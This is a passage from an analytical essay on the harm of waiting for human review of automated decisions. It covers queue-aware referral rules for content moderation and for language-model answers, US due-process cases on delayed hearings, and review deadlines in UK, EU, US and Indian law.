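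The agency also reconsiders holds while people wait. TIGTA describes a weekly analysis that identifies selected returns with a low chance of theft and releases them without checking the filer's identity. It released almost 634,000 returns between the 2023 and 2025 processing years. This is a sensible way to use the break-even wait, because a hold that was worthwhile for the first week may not be for the sixth, especially if new information has made theft less likely.

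### A rule that looks at the queue

An organisation can't work out a new break-even wait by hand for each of several million posts. Lykouris and Weng offer a rule that software can apply as each post arrives, based on how many posts are already waiting for review.

In their model, the software has information about a post's type and how harm varies among posts of that type, but not about how harmful the individual post is. It provisionally keeps or removes the post, whichever does less harm on average. Let *r* now be the average loss per period from the software's decision. In one of their examples, a text post is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good, so either decision has an average loss of 0.5. A video is harmful 95% of the time, so the software removes it, and the average loss is only 0.05.

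People look at a post for ℓ periods, its lifetime. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is *r*ℓ, where *r* is the expected loss per period. If a reviewer reaches it after *d* periods, the expected loss is *rd*. The benefit of a review therefore depends on how uncertain the software's decision is, how much harm a mistake does and how much of the post's lifetime is left.

The software refers the post if

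β*r*ℓ ≥ *Q*,

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already in the queue. The left side is the loss that a review could avoid, and *Q* stands for the delay that one more post would cause. The constant β puts the two on the same scale. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(*K*ℓ), where *K* is the number of types and ℓ the longest lifetime.

With four types and a lifetime of 2,500 periods, β is 1/100. A post that loses 0.2 per period would lose 500 over its lifetime, so the software refers it if no more than five similar posts are waiting. For a post that loses 0.4 per period, the limit is ten. A free reviewer takes the oldest post of the type for which the number of waiting posts times the review speed is largest.

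Two simpler policies show why the queue matters. Suppose one post arrives each period and the reviewer can finish one every two periods on average. If the software refers nothing, every post does its full expected harm, although the reviewer could have reviewed half of them. If it refers everything, the queue grows without end, and eventually, by the time the reviewer reaches a post, nobody is viewing it any more.

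Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an ideal system that has the same reviewers but no delay. In this example, the extra loss per period is at least *r*ℓ/2 if the software never refers posts for review and, over a long enough time, at least *r*ℓ/6 if it always does. Under the new rule, the extra loss grows no faster than √(*K*ℓ), apart from a constant and a smaller term. If posts stay popular for four times as long, the minimum losses for the two simple policies quadruple, while the maximum loss for the new rule roughly doubles.

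The square root comes from balancing two losses. Under the rule, the queue for a type never exceeds β*r*ℓ + 1 posts, so a small β keeps waits short. But a small β also leaves more posts without a review, and the loss from those grows in proportion to 1/β. Setting β to 1/√(*K*ℓ) makes the two losses grow at the same rate. Lykouris and Weng also proved that no rule of a broad class can do much better. In some settings, every rule that doesn't choose at random or change over time loses at least √ℓ/6 per period more than the ideal.

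A simulation of 500,000 periods used two types of post. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. Posts arrived about 1.6 times as fast as the reviewers could read them. The rule's extra loss stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, and their losses generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of the five used the actual arrival rates and number of reviewers in each period, so even an accurate forecast was a poor substitute for counting the posts in the queue.

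These results assume that the software already has accurate estimates of how harmful each type tends to be. If it has to learn this from reviews, a rule based only on the current post can fail badly. In another simulation, text posts always had the longer queue, so reviewers never saw a video. With no data on videos, the software kept them all online, although 95% were harmful. The solution was to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the software has too little data on. A review can therefore be worth more than the harm it prevents in one case, because it also improves later automatic decisions.

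Lykouris and Weng count the harm of exposing people to bad posts and of removing good ones. They don't count reviewers' wages, and they assume that reviewers never make mistakes. They also don't choose the interim state separately from the automatic decision. This causes no problem in their model, where either kind of mistake lasts for the post's whole lifetime, but it would for the shop, whose best interim state differs from its best automatic decision.

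### A price that rises with the backlog

Saketos and colleagues assign a cost to waiting in a system where a language model answers questions and can send doubtful ones to human experts. The operator pays *c*ₑ for each wrong answer, a fee for each question sent to an expert, and a holding cost for each period a question spends in the queue.

The system refers a question when

*c*ₑ × (chance that the model is wrong) > *M*(*b*),

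where *b* is the number of questions already waiting. *M*(*b*) is the marginal cost of a referral, which consists of the expert's fee and the expected increase in all future costs from adding one question to the queue. Saketos and colleagues proved that this is the best possible policy in their model and that *M*(*b*) never falls as the backlog grows. A longer queue can therefore only make the system more willing to accept the model's answer.

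In their main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, an expert 0.25, and each period in the queue 0.03. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing one question per period, and the queue has room for eight. From their formulas, we can work out the rule for the last period, when no later questions are coming:

| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost of a referral | Refer if the model's chance of being right is below |
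|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 8 | No room | Never |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right goes to an expert when the queue is empty and straight to the user when three questions are waiting. In earlier periods, the added harm of sending one more answer for review also includes the effect on questions that haven't arrived yet.

The system has to learn how reliable the language model is. For each question, the model generates 20 answers, and the system takes the most common one and uses the share that agree as a measure of confidence. Experts' reviews show how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but the system gets no such feedback on answers it accepts. If the model is lucky early on, the system could overestimate its accuracy, stop referring questions to experts, and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate. The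 learning rule, KL-PBD, therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, and refers more questions until there is enough evidence for a better estimate.

In one test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. Its accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement among answers unless they were unanimous, and even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time. Saketos and colleagues ran 50,000 questions at several expert speeds and compared KL-PBD with a rule that also learns from reviews but ignores the queue. The table gives each rule's extra loss compared with a policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start, with one wrong answer counting as a loss of one unit.

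| Chance that the experts finish a question in each period | Rule that counts the queue | Rule that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 10,060 |
| 35% | 84 | 5,485 |
| 70% | 81 | 1,754 |
| 100% | 113 | 158 |

When experts are slow, a rule that ignores the queue leads to up to 10,000 more wrong answers than one that accounts for it, or one extra for every five questions. In that case, the queue is full about half of the time. When experts finish every question immediately, no queue forms and the two rules do about equally well. The remaining difference arises because the rules require different amounts of evidence.

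The experts in this model are always right, so the test shows the benefit of watching the queue, not the benefit of human review. The operator also chooses every cost. The holding cost could represent a patient's anxiety or only the chance that a customer cancels a subscription. It is the same for every question, so a question about a rash would have the same holding cost as one about chest pain.

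### Harms with no common unit

The decision rule adds harms together, so it must measure them in the same unit. That is easy when a seller loses profits and a buyer loses money, but any exchange rate between a day in jail and a stolen bank balance would be arbitrary. Adding harms also allows many small losses to outweigh one very large one. If enough buyers lose $10 each, the sum could appear to justify keeping an innocent person in a cell for a month, which most people would reject however many buyers lost money.

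A defender of the rule can answer that a rough comparison is often enough. If 90% of Meta's decisions to hide posts are overturned, Meta needs to judge only whether leaving up a violating post is more than nine times as harmful as hiding an acceptable one. People who refuse to make such comparisons still make decisions that depend on them. A judge who detains a suspect has decided that the danger to others outweighs the suspect's liberty, even without using numbers.

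This answer works well when the harms are similar in kind, but it doesn't deal with the worry about adding up small losses. An organisation can address that worry by setting limits first and using the rule only within them. It might decide, for example, that nobody should spend more than a day in a cell because of an unchecked face match, however much money is at stake. The rule can then help decide which matches to check first.

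### When the organisation doesn't bear the wait

The organisation that estimates the harm rate usually doesn't suffer the harm, so it has a reason to set the rate too low. Suppose the marketplace refunds cheated buyers but loses only $6 a day in commission when it suspends an honest shop. Counting only its own losses, it values a wrongful closure at $300 instead of $3,000. Closing the shop automatically then costs it 0.7 × 300 = $210 on average, while a review would cost it at least $221, even with no wait. It will therefore close the shop without a review, although this does more harm than any other option in the first table unless the review takes more than about four weeks.

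Low estimates can therefore lead to more automated mistakes as well as longer waits. A regulator that measured only the queue would miss this problem, because the shop would never enter the queue.

Leaving the harm of delay out of the calculation is arguably worse than estimating it badly, because it treats waiting as harmless. A written estimate can be wrong, but other people can challenge it. Sellers could show the marketplace their accounts, and a regulator could ask why the marketplace values their losses at a tenth of the true amount. Outsiders can only do this if they can see the estimate. The rule can't make an organisation honest, and one that keeps its estimates secret could use the calculation to make a self-serving choice look scientific.

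### Too few reviewers

Counting the harm of delay can also give an organisation an excuse for hiring too few reviewers. If the marketplace dismisses half its reviewers, the queue grows, fewer cases qualify for referral under the rule, and more shops get an automatic decision. Each of those decisions may be the least harmful option that day, but only because the marketplace cut its staff earlier.

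In simulations with artificial data, Saketos and colleagues raised the holding cost, the penalty for keeping questions waiting, a hundredfold. The share of questions that went to experts fell from 50% to 23%, and the share of correct answers fell from 91% to 81%.

But the same price can justify hiring more reviewers. Suppose the marketplace's team can finish ten cases a day and receives 9.5, so 19 cases are open on average. At $42 a day each, their waiting does $798 of harm every day. If the team could finish 11, about six cases would be open and the harm would fall to $266 a day. The added capacity would cost the marketplace $50 a day and prevent $532 of harm a day. More hiring would be worthwhile until the team could finish about 12 cases a day, at which point it would be idle nearly a quarter of the time.

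The number of reviewers should therefore be part of the decision. Lee and colleagues do this for content moderation, choosing the number of reviewers together with the share of posts that an initial filter removes from the queue. They add up the costs of hiring, filtering, the model's mistakes and congestion. They found that ordinary measures of a model's accuracy reflect the total cost only when hiring or filtering costs dominate.

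An organisation that cites the harm of delay when refusing reviews, but not when setting its budget, can be accused of making excuses. The Oversight Board made a similar point about Meta's cross-check programme, where more moderators would have allowed more second reviews and Meta chose how many moderators to provide.

### Mistakes that lead to another queue

An automatic decision may only postpone the wait for human review. If the marketplace automatically closed 100 shops like this one, 70 of the owners would be honest and have reason to appeal. If all 70 appealed, the marketplace would save at most 30 reviews, and the honest owners would wait with their shops closed. Honest owners who gave up on appealing would reduce the number of reviews but would lose even more than those who waited.

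Letting a harmful case through can also create a wait. When the tax agency wrongly accepts a thief's return, the real taxpayer joins the 20-month queue for identity theft victims.

This is a serious objection to any comparison between a slow human and an instant machine. The rule can account for it by counting the wait for an appeal as part of the harm of a mistake, which is why the false positive in the shop example costs 50 days of profit. If appeals took 100 days, a wrongful closure would cost $6,000, and the marketplace should close far fewer shops without a review. The calculation should also include the congestion that appeals cause, especially when the same reviewers handle both queues. Organisations that leave this out will overestimate how much reviewing time automation saves.

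### Faster reviews and more mistakes

An organisation that assigns a dollar cost to waiting will want its reviewers to work faster, but hurried reviewers make more mistakes. For the shop, each percentage point of lost accuracy costs 0.01 × (0.7 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 5,000) = $36, while each day of waiting costs $42. Saving a day is therefore worth losing a little over one percentage point of accuracy.

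Whether faster review is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how busy the queue is. If a team receives 9.5 cases a day and speeds up from 10 to 10.5 cases a day, the average time to a decision falls from two days to one. This 5% increase in speed would reduce overall harm as long as accuracy fell by no more than about 1.2 percentage points. In a quiet queue, the same increase would save almost no waiting time, so even a small loss of accuracy would increase overall harm.

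The marketplace can include this in the rule by measuring accuracy at different speeds instead of assuming that it stays at 90% when the backlog grows. Neither queue model accounts for this, because both assume perfect reviewers. Lykouris and Weng list reviewers of varying skill as a question for later research. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to shorten the time a case waits for a reviewer than the time the reviewer spends reading it. Waiting is also most of the delay in a busy queue.

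## Legal limits on how long a person may be kept waiting

An organisation that doesn't suffer from a wait has little reason to shorten it unless the law gives it one. American courts can rule that a government agency has kept someone waiting too long, and the questions they ask resemble the comparison of harms in the previous section. Some newer laws instead set a deadline in hours or days. Others provide for human review but set no deadline.

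### Eldridge's year without benefits

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Property can include a licence, a job or a benefit that the law entitles someone to. The person normally has a right to some kind of hearing, so most disputes are about how thorough the hearing must be and whether it must happen before the government acts.

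In 1972 a state agency reviewed the case of a man named Eldridge, who had received federal disability benefits for four years. It sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he had recovered. His payments stopped after July. He could ask the agency to reconsider and then ask for a hearing, but he argued that the hearing should come before the payments stopped. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected this on behalf of the Supreme Court and set out three factors that determine how much process the government owes:

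- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would lower that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the extra safeguard would cost.

Powell counted the length of the wait under the first factor. The government admitted that a decision came 10 to 11 months after a request for a hearing. A recipient had to go through reconsideration first, so someone whose benefits had stopped by mistake would go without them for over a year. Powell accepted that this could cause significant hardship. But a recipient who won would get all the missed payments, and the benefit, unlike welfare, didn't depend on being poor. Some recipients had savings or a working spouse, and those who fell into poverty could apply for other help. The decision to stop benefits rested mainly on doctors' reports, which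 Powell considered so reliable that a hearing would add little.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because a recipient might have nothing else to live on while waiting. The right to an early hearing therefore depends partly on how quickly waiting harms the person.

Powell's reasoning is weakest where it relies on back payment, since a lump sum doesn't give an evicted family its home back. He also held that procedures should fit the usual case rather than the rare exception. The people harmed most by a long wait are often exceptions, so a procedure can pass this test and still ruin some of them.

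### Ninety days for a banker

Eldridge wanted an earlier hearing, while the banker in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988) complained that a hearing after his suspension would take too long. Mallen was president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and in January the FDIC suspended him. The law required the FDIC to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60 days. The FDIC scheduled the hearing for 19 days after he asked and expected to decide within 30 days after that, but he sued before the hearing took place.

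The justices unanimously upheld the procedure. They accepted that an unjustified delay eventually becomes unconstitutional, but held that a court can't judge a delay by its length alone. It has to ask three questions, each of which corresponds to something in the decision rule:

| The court's question | In the decision rule | In Mallen's case |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the person's interest, and how much does the delay harm it? | The harm rate and the wait | He lost his livelihood for up to 90 days, though the indictment had already damaged his reputation |
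| What justifies the delay, and how does that relate to the reason for acting? | The value of a careful review, and the harm of releasing the case meanwhile | The FDIC needed time to weigh the evidence, and his return might threaten depositors or public confidence |
| How likely is it that the interim decision is mistaken? | The probability of error | Unlikely, because a grand jury had found probable cause |

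The justices thought that a rushed decision could hurt Mallen too. The FDIC could keep a banker suspended if his return *might* do harm, so an official who had to decide quickly and was still in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

That is a real reason to wait, and the decision rule can express it. As before, *p* is the chance that the suspicion is right and *h*₁ the daily harm of a hold to an innocent person. One more day of review is worthwhile if

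(fall in the chance of a wrong final decision) × (harm of a wrong decision) > (1 − *p*)*h*₁.

Suppose an innocent banker loses $500 a day and a wrong final decision does $100,000 of harm. If the chance that he is innocent is 10%, a day of suspension does $50 of expected harm, and it pays for itself by lowering the chance of a wrong decision by just 0.05 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, the day has to lower it by 0.25 points. (These figures are invented.)

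A delay makes a decision more accurate only if someone spends the time gathering or weighing evidence. If a file sits in a queue for 80 of the 90 days, those 80 days add harm without improving accuracy. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted Congress's judgement that the FDIC might need all 90 days, without distinguishing time spent working on a case from time the case spent waiting. The Court held only that 90 days won't always be too long and that most such delays will probably be justified, so a banker with a stronger case might still succeed.

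The answer to the third question mattered most, and it would be much less favourable to an agency that relied on a software flag. A grand jury is independent of the FDIC, but the tax agency holds refunds based on its own identity filters, and 52% of the returns they selected in 2024 were legitimate. By the same reasoning, a court should allow a shorter maximum wait for a refund stopped by a filter than for a banker charged by a grand jury, unless waiting for the refund does much less harm.

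But an independent finding is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Justice Antonin Scalia applied the same reasoning for a unanimous court in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), after an employer suspended a worker without pay following his arrest. Scalia held that the arrest and charges sufficiently assured that the employer had reasonable grounds, so it didn't owe the worker a hearing before suspending him. Angela Lipps had also been arrested and charged, after a face match that nobody had properly checked. If she had held a government job, her employer could probably have suspended her without a prior hearing, treating the arrest and charges as confirmation of the match even though both resulted from it. In *Homar*, the justices sent back to a lower court the question of whether the later hearing came soon enough.

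### A hearing after the penalty

John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. In June 1976 one of them, Be Alert, finished second at Monticello Raceway, and a urine test showed a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The state suspended his licence for 15 days from 10 July. He could demand a hearing, but the law set no date for it, gave the racing board 30 days afterwards to decide, and kept the suspension in force in the meantime. Even if the board had heard him on the first day, it could lawfully have waited until two weeks after his suspension ended to clear him.

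In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had violated due process by suspending a horse trainer for 15 days without assuring him a prompt hearing afterward. A drug test on his horse gave the state enough reason to suspend Barchi before hearing him. But once the suspension began, he had an overriding interest in a quick answer, and the state offered no reason for any appreciable delay. The Court later accepted a wait of up to 90 days in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). Mallen, a suspended bank official, would have a meaningful chance to be heard during his suspension, whereas Barchi and others like him were as likely as not to have none until their suspensions had ended.

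Four justices explained in a separate opinion why the wait was so damaging. When the state suspends a trainer, the owners immediately move their horses to another trainer so that they can keep racing, and they often leave them there. A trainer can lose the clients of a career in a few days. The four justices concluded that the hearing must take place before the suspension or immediately after it begins, while it can still prevent this loss. As with a viral post, most of the harm comes early, so a late review can prevent little of it.

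They also doubted that the state needed to act so fast, since 16 days passed between the positive test and the suspension. An agency that takes two weeks to impose a hold could often use that time to hear the person's side.

### Vermont's 90-day deadlines

Courts can rule that an agency took too long in a particular case, but they have had less success in setting a time limit for all cases.

Leon Day lost his disability benefits in Vermont and waited 167 days for the agency to reconsider, then another 173 for a hearing. He sued on behalf of everyone in the state in the same position. The trial court examined 77 randomly chosen reconsiderations. Twenty-seven had taken more than 90 days, and the court found periods of unexplained delay in all 27. It gave the agency 90 days for each reconsideration and 90 more to hold a hearing. If the agency was late, it had to pay the claimant in the meantime.

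The U.S. Supreme Court rejected those deadlines in *Heckler v. Day* (1984). The government conceded that the law required a hearing within a reasonable time and that it had kept Day waiting too long. But five of the nine justices held that a court could not impose deadlines on all future disability claims, because Congress had considered such deadlines almost every year since 1975 and repeatedly declined to set them.

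Congress had been afraid that examiners would rush. A House committee warned in 1982 that strict limits could produce wrong decisions, because examiners need time in difficult cases to collect medical evidence and reason well. There was some evidence for this, as congressional staff had found that state offices in New York and New Jersey sped up their cases at the expense of quality and had still not fully recovered by 1981. The majority also worried that if each court set its own deadline, the agency would have to move staff from state to state to meet them, and claimants in states without a deadline would wait longer.

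The size of the backlog partly supports these worries. In 1983 about 800 judges had to hear more than 320,000 disability cases a year, or about 400 each, and each judge had a record 221 cases pending. If the backlog was stable, Little's law puts the average wait at about 200 days. Cutting it to 90 days would have meant clearing about 120 extra cases per judge, nearly four months' work, while new cases kept arriving. The agency could have done this by hiring temporary judges. Otherwise, it would have had to shorten hearings.

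Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, replied that none of this had happened in Vermont. The agency's own policy was to hold hearings within 90 days, but it had done so for only 57% of them. After the trial court made the policy compulsory, the agency missed the deadline once in 28 months, without adding staff. The court's order also included nine exceptions that stopped the clock, for example when a claimant offered new medical evidence or caused the delay.

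Marshall thought the high rate of mistakes made the waits more serious. In Vermont, 21.3% of claimants who asked for reconsideration won, as did 56.2% of those who went on to a hearing. More than half of the people waiting for a hearing were therefore entitled to the money they were living without. Marshall thought back payment couldn't adequately repair the hardship this caused, because a disabled person by definition can't earn a living in the meantime.

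The dissent is more persuasive on the facts. Its distinction between time an agency uses and time it can't account for is also a better test than a count of days, because only time the agency uses makes decisions more accurate. But Vermont needed three judges, and its experience is weak evidence of what would happen with 800. To protect the quality of decisions, the order also set no limit on the time between the hearing and the decision. That was a weakness, although Marshall counted it as a strength. An agency under pressure could hold every hearing by the 90th day and let the cases pile up afterwards.

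The U.S. Supreme Court left individuals free to sue over their own delays. A lawsuit helps someone with a lawyer, but it moves one person forward without shortening the queue. Congress could still set deadlines, and had already given the agency 90 days to settle some disputes that didn't involve disability. Three decades later, half of the disability claimants who appealed were waiting more than 839 days.

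### Four business days for a suspicious payment

The constitutional right to due process limits only the government. It does not protect a customer whose bank has frozen an account or someone whose post Meta has hidden, so any limit on how long they wait has to come from legislation or a contract.

Britain has a detailed limit for payments. In most cases, the money must reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the RPC, a committee that scrutinises the government's assessments of new rules. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud has had longer. In *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, explains how it expects banks to use the extra time.

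The time limit runs from when the bank receives the payment order, so time in a reviewer's queue counts. To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything they need to do, unless the law forbids this. It then has until the end of the fourth business day to pay or refuse. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide. It must pay as soon as it has established that it should, so a policy of always waiting until the fourth day would break the rules.

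A wait counted in business days can be longer than it sounds. If a bank that works Monday to Friday receives an order on the Thursday before Easter, the fourth business day is the Friday of the following week, eight days later.

A software score alone may not be enough to start the delay. The Financial Conduct Authority wants an objective factual basis, not speculation, and notes that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because many honest customers pay erratically. The bank can consider its software's assessment, but an unusual pattern is only a reason to look further. If the queue is so long that nobody reviews the payment by the end of the next business day, the bank loses the right to the longer delay.

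A bank that uses the delay has to cover any interest and charges the payer incurs because of it, including another company's late fee, even if the bank never makes the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as lost profit on an investment the customer couldn't make in time. According to a government memorandum published by Better Regulation, a similar duty already applied to payments that banks make late in breach of the ordinary rules. The payer therefore has much the same claim for money whether or not the delay was lawful, although a bank that breaks the rules also has to answer to the regulator.

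The compensation goes only to the bank's own customer. If a British shop's bank delayed an employee's wages, the shop could recover its charges, but the employee could not use this rule to recover a late fee on the rent.

The four-day limit doesn't apply to the receiving bank either. It may hold incoming money if releasing it would break money-laundering law, or if circumstances outside the bank's control prevent it from finding out in time whether it would. The Financial Conduct Authority expects the bank to act "as quickly as practicable" but sets no fixed number of days. Brazil's Pix rules set a fixed limit for both banks.

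### Two weeks for a rider, 48 hours for an image

The European Union's Platform Work Directive lets people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, ask the platform to review a decision that an automated system took or supported, for example to withhold pay. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so a rider's protection depends on what their country has done.

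The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from that person or their representative.

| | Suspicious payment, UK | Platform work, EU | Intimate image, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the bank receives the payment order | When the platform receives the request for review | When the platform receives a valid request |
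| Limit | End of the fourth business day | Two weeks | 48 hours |
| Protected | The payer | The worker | The person shown |
| Cost of a breach | Interest and charges, and action by the regulator | Penalties under national law | Action by the Federal Trade Commission, including fines |

A rider who lives on each week's earnings and makes €80 a day, six days a week, would lose €960 while waiting two weeks for a reply about a wrongful suspension. The directive also requires a human to make the decision to suspend, which should prevent some mistakes but may put the wait before the decision instead of after it.

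48 hours is also a long time for an image that spreads quickly. If the rate of new views halves every six hours, 99.6% of the views happen within that time. Meta could have removed Neymar's video within this limit and still not prevented most of its views. The limit helps more when an image circulates slowly or when a person spots a new copy early.

### A review with no date

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where it allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, can give their side and can contest the result. The article sets no deadline for the human's decision and doesn't specify what happens to the person's account or application until then. Elsewhere, the regulation requires companies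 to tell people within a month what they have done about a request, and allows up to three months in complex cases.

The right also covers only decisions that software makes alone. A company could argue that a case in a review queue has had no such decision yet, because a human will make it. That argument is weaker if the hold itself does serious harm, but anyone challenging the hold would first have to rebut the company's argument.

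The version of Colorado's AI law that the state passed in 2024, and postponed before it took effect, would have let people appeal when an AI system had helped to refuse them something like a loan, a home or medical care. The appeal had to include human review where technically feasible. The law made an exception where an appeal was not in the person's best interest, including where delay might endanger their life or safety. This exception makes sense if the appeal would hold up something urgent, but it doesn't help someone who has been refused urgent treatment. That person needs a faster appeal, and the law set no deadline for any appeal.

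### When the deadline is shorter than the queue

An organisation that can't meet a deadline can hire more reviewers, hurry the ones it has, or let software decide more cases, which is usually the cheapest option.

The number of cases the software must decide to meet a time limit depends on how overloaded the review team is. Suppose a platform's team can review 100 requests a day and receives 99. If we treat the team as one very fast reviewer, the M/M/1 model predicts that requests will take one day on average and that about 14% will take longer than two. To finish 99% within 48 hours, the team can accept no more than about 97.7 a day, so the software has to decide only one or two a day. These can be the cases where its confidence is highest, so little harm is likely. If 150 requests arrive each day, the software has to decide 52 of them, more than a third. Many of those will be cases it would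 otherwise have deferred to a reviewer for good reason.

Which mistakes result depends on which ones the organisation is penalised for. The Take It Down Act penalises a platform for removing an image late, but protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The safest policy for the platform is therefore to remove everything on request, without a review, which harms people whose lawful pictures somebody else wants removed.

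British banks face a similar imbalance. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, while an honest customer whose payment they delay can claim only interest and charges. If a bank still has an unresolved suspicion on the fourth day, it saves the most money by refusing the payment. Some firms consulted by the Financial Conduct Authority asked what they should do in this position. The regulator answered that the delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank may refuse a payment, so an unresolved suspicion doesn't give the bank a new right to refuse.

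In the disability cases, deadlines had mixed effects on human decisions. Quality fell in New York and New Jersey, but Vermont met its deadline with no visible drop in quality. Because people decided all of those claims, the cases can't show whether deadlines lead to more automation.

Meta's cross-check programme had a time limit for reviewing ordinary users' posts, which probably made many mistaken first findings, often automated ones, final. But Meta set that limit itself, and could have hired more reviewers or left the posts up.

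British banks' records could eventually provide better evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to note why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they then made or refused it. If refusals cluster on the fourth day, the deadline is probably causing them. In 2024 the regulator planned to collect these figures through its ordinary supervision and to consult later on a permanent system. Some firms had asked it to count how many of the delayed payments turned out to be legitimate, which would also show how many honest customers have to wait under the four-day limit.

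## Moving the cost of waiting off the person

When a British bank delays a suspicious payment, it has to cover any interest and charges the payer incurs as a result. This doesn't shorten the wait, but it shifts part of the loss to the bank. Other measures also change who bears the loss from a wait, though it isn't always the organisation. They are useful when an organisation can't hire enough reviewers or can't meet a deadline safely.

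### Holding only the disputed money

A bank that suspects one payment can hold that sum and leave the rest of the account available. Suppose a stranger sends ₹5,000 of stolen money to a shopkeeper in India who has ₹200,000 in the bank. If the bank holds only the ₹5,000 instead of freezing the whole account, the shopkeeper can still pay staff and suppliers.

Indian courts have recently heard complaints about broader freezes. *'Money Mule' Suspicion Cannot Justify Account Freeze* (Das, 2026) reports that the Calcutta High Court ordered the State Bank of India to unfreeze a businessman's account immediately, holding that the central bank's guidelines did not specifically authorise a freeze on mere suspicion. *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (Singh, 2026) records a challenge in the Delhi High Court to another bank's policy of blocking withdrawals in real time when an account exceeded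 a limit the bank had set.

In August 2026 the Supreme Court of India ordered the country's central bank to set a standard procedure for temporary holds. Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* describes the draft that followed in September. Banks would use AI to flag unusual transfers of ₹1,000 or more, freeze only the disputed sum, and give the customer 20 days to show that the transfer was legitimate.

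The RBI issued the final directions on 27 November. They cover six categories of bank, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026), and they shorten every stage.

| | September draft | Final directions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to decide after an explanation | 10 days | 7 days |
| End of the hold, if no authority extends it | Within 60 days | 31st day after the bank reports the case to the police, if its own checks satisfy it |
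| Holds on whole accounts | Only as a last resort | Allowed, but not "mechanically" |
| In force | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027, or earlier if a bank chooses |

If every stage takes its full time, a hold lasts about 45 days. A customer who explains on the first day should have the bank's decision about a week later. But seven days to answer is short for someone ill or travelling, and if the customer doesn't answer, the bank must report the case to the police. Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) reports that the bank must promptly give its reasons, explain how to get the hold removed and name someone to contact. Isabel in New Zealand went five days without most of this information.

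The final wording seems to leave banks more room to freeze a whole account than the draft did. Release on the 31st day also depends on the bank being satisfied with its own checks, so a bank that is slow to finish them has an excuse to keep holding the money. Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, doubts that small co-operative banks can use the new power fairly because, unlike large banks, they can't run a fraud desk around the clock. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) notes that banks must keep the dates and reasons for each hold for five years. Nobody knows yet how the directions will work in practice, but researchers could eventually use these records to find out.

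A narrow hold does little to help someone whose disputed payment is most of their money, like the assistant in Brazil waiting for her salary. It also leaves other fraud victims at some risk. A mule account may contain money from several thefts, and if the bank holds only the sum one victim has reported, the account's owner can withdraw the rest.

Narrow holds may also be more common than broad ones. In the marketplace example, when the chance of fraud was above *h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂), or 23%, suspending a shop during review did less harm than letting it trade. If a narrower restriction cost an honest shop $10 a day instead of $60 and still stopped the fraud, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Each honest shop would lose less, but the marketplace would have good reason to restrict many more of them.

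### Benefits that continue until the hearing

New York City's welfare agency used to stop a family's payments before holding a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the U.S. Supreme Court required the agency to let recipients put their case in person to an impartial official before it stopped paying them. This moved the cost of a slow hearing from the family to the agency.

The Court accepted that the agency would probably never recover what it paid to people who then lost their hearings, because they would have no money to repay it. But the Court suggested that the agency could limit this expense by holding hearings promptly.

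Continuing payments during the wait can give an agency a large incentive to hold hearings sooner. Suppose a benefit pays $1,500 a month, a hearing takes 11 months, and 56 of every 100 people who ask for one win, as in Vermont. The winners get the same total whether the agency pays them during the wait or afterwards. The other 44 receive a total of $726,000 if payments continue. Cutting the wait to three months would reduce that to $198,000, a saving of $5,280 per hearing, which would pay for a good deal of a judge's time. If payments stop during the wait, the agency saves nothing in benefits by hurrying. But even a large saving may not lead to more hearings if benefits and judges' salaries come out of different budgets.

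Vermont's disability agency almost always met the trial court's 90-day deadline once it had to pay claimants for missing it. This is some evidence that the incentive works, though the deadline alone may have caused the improvement.

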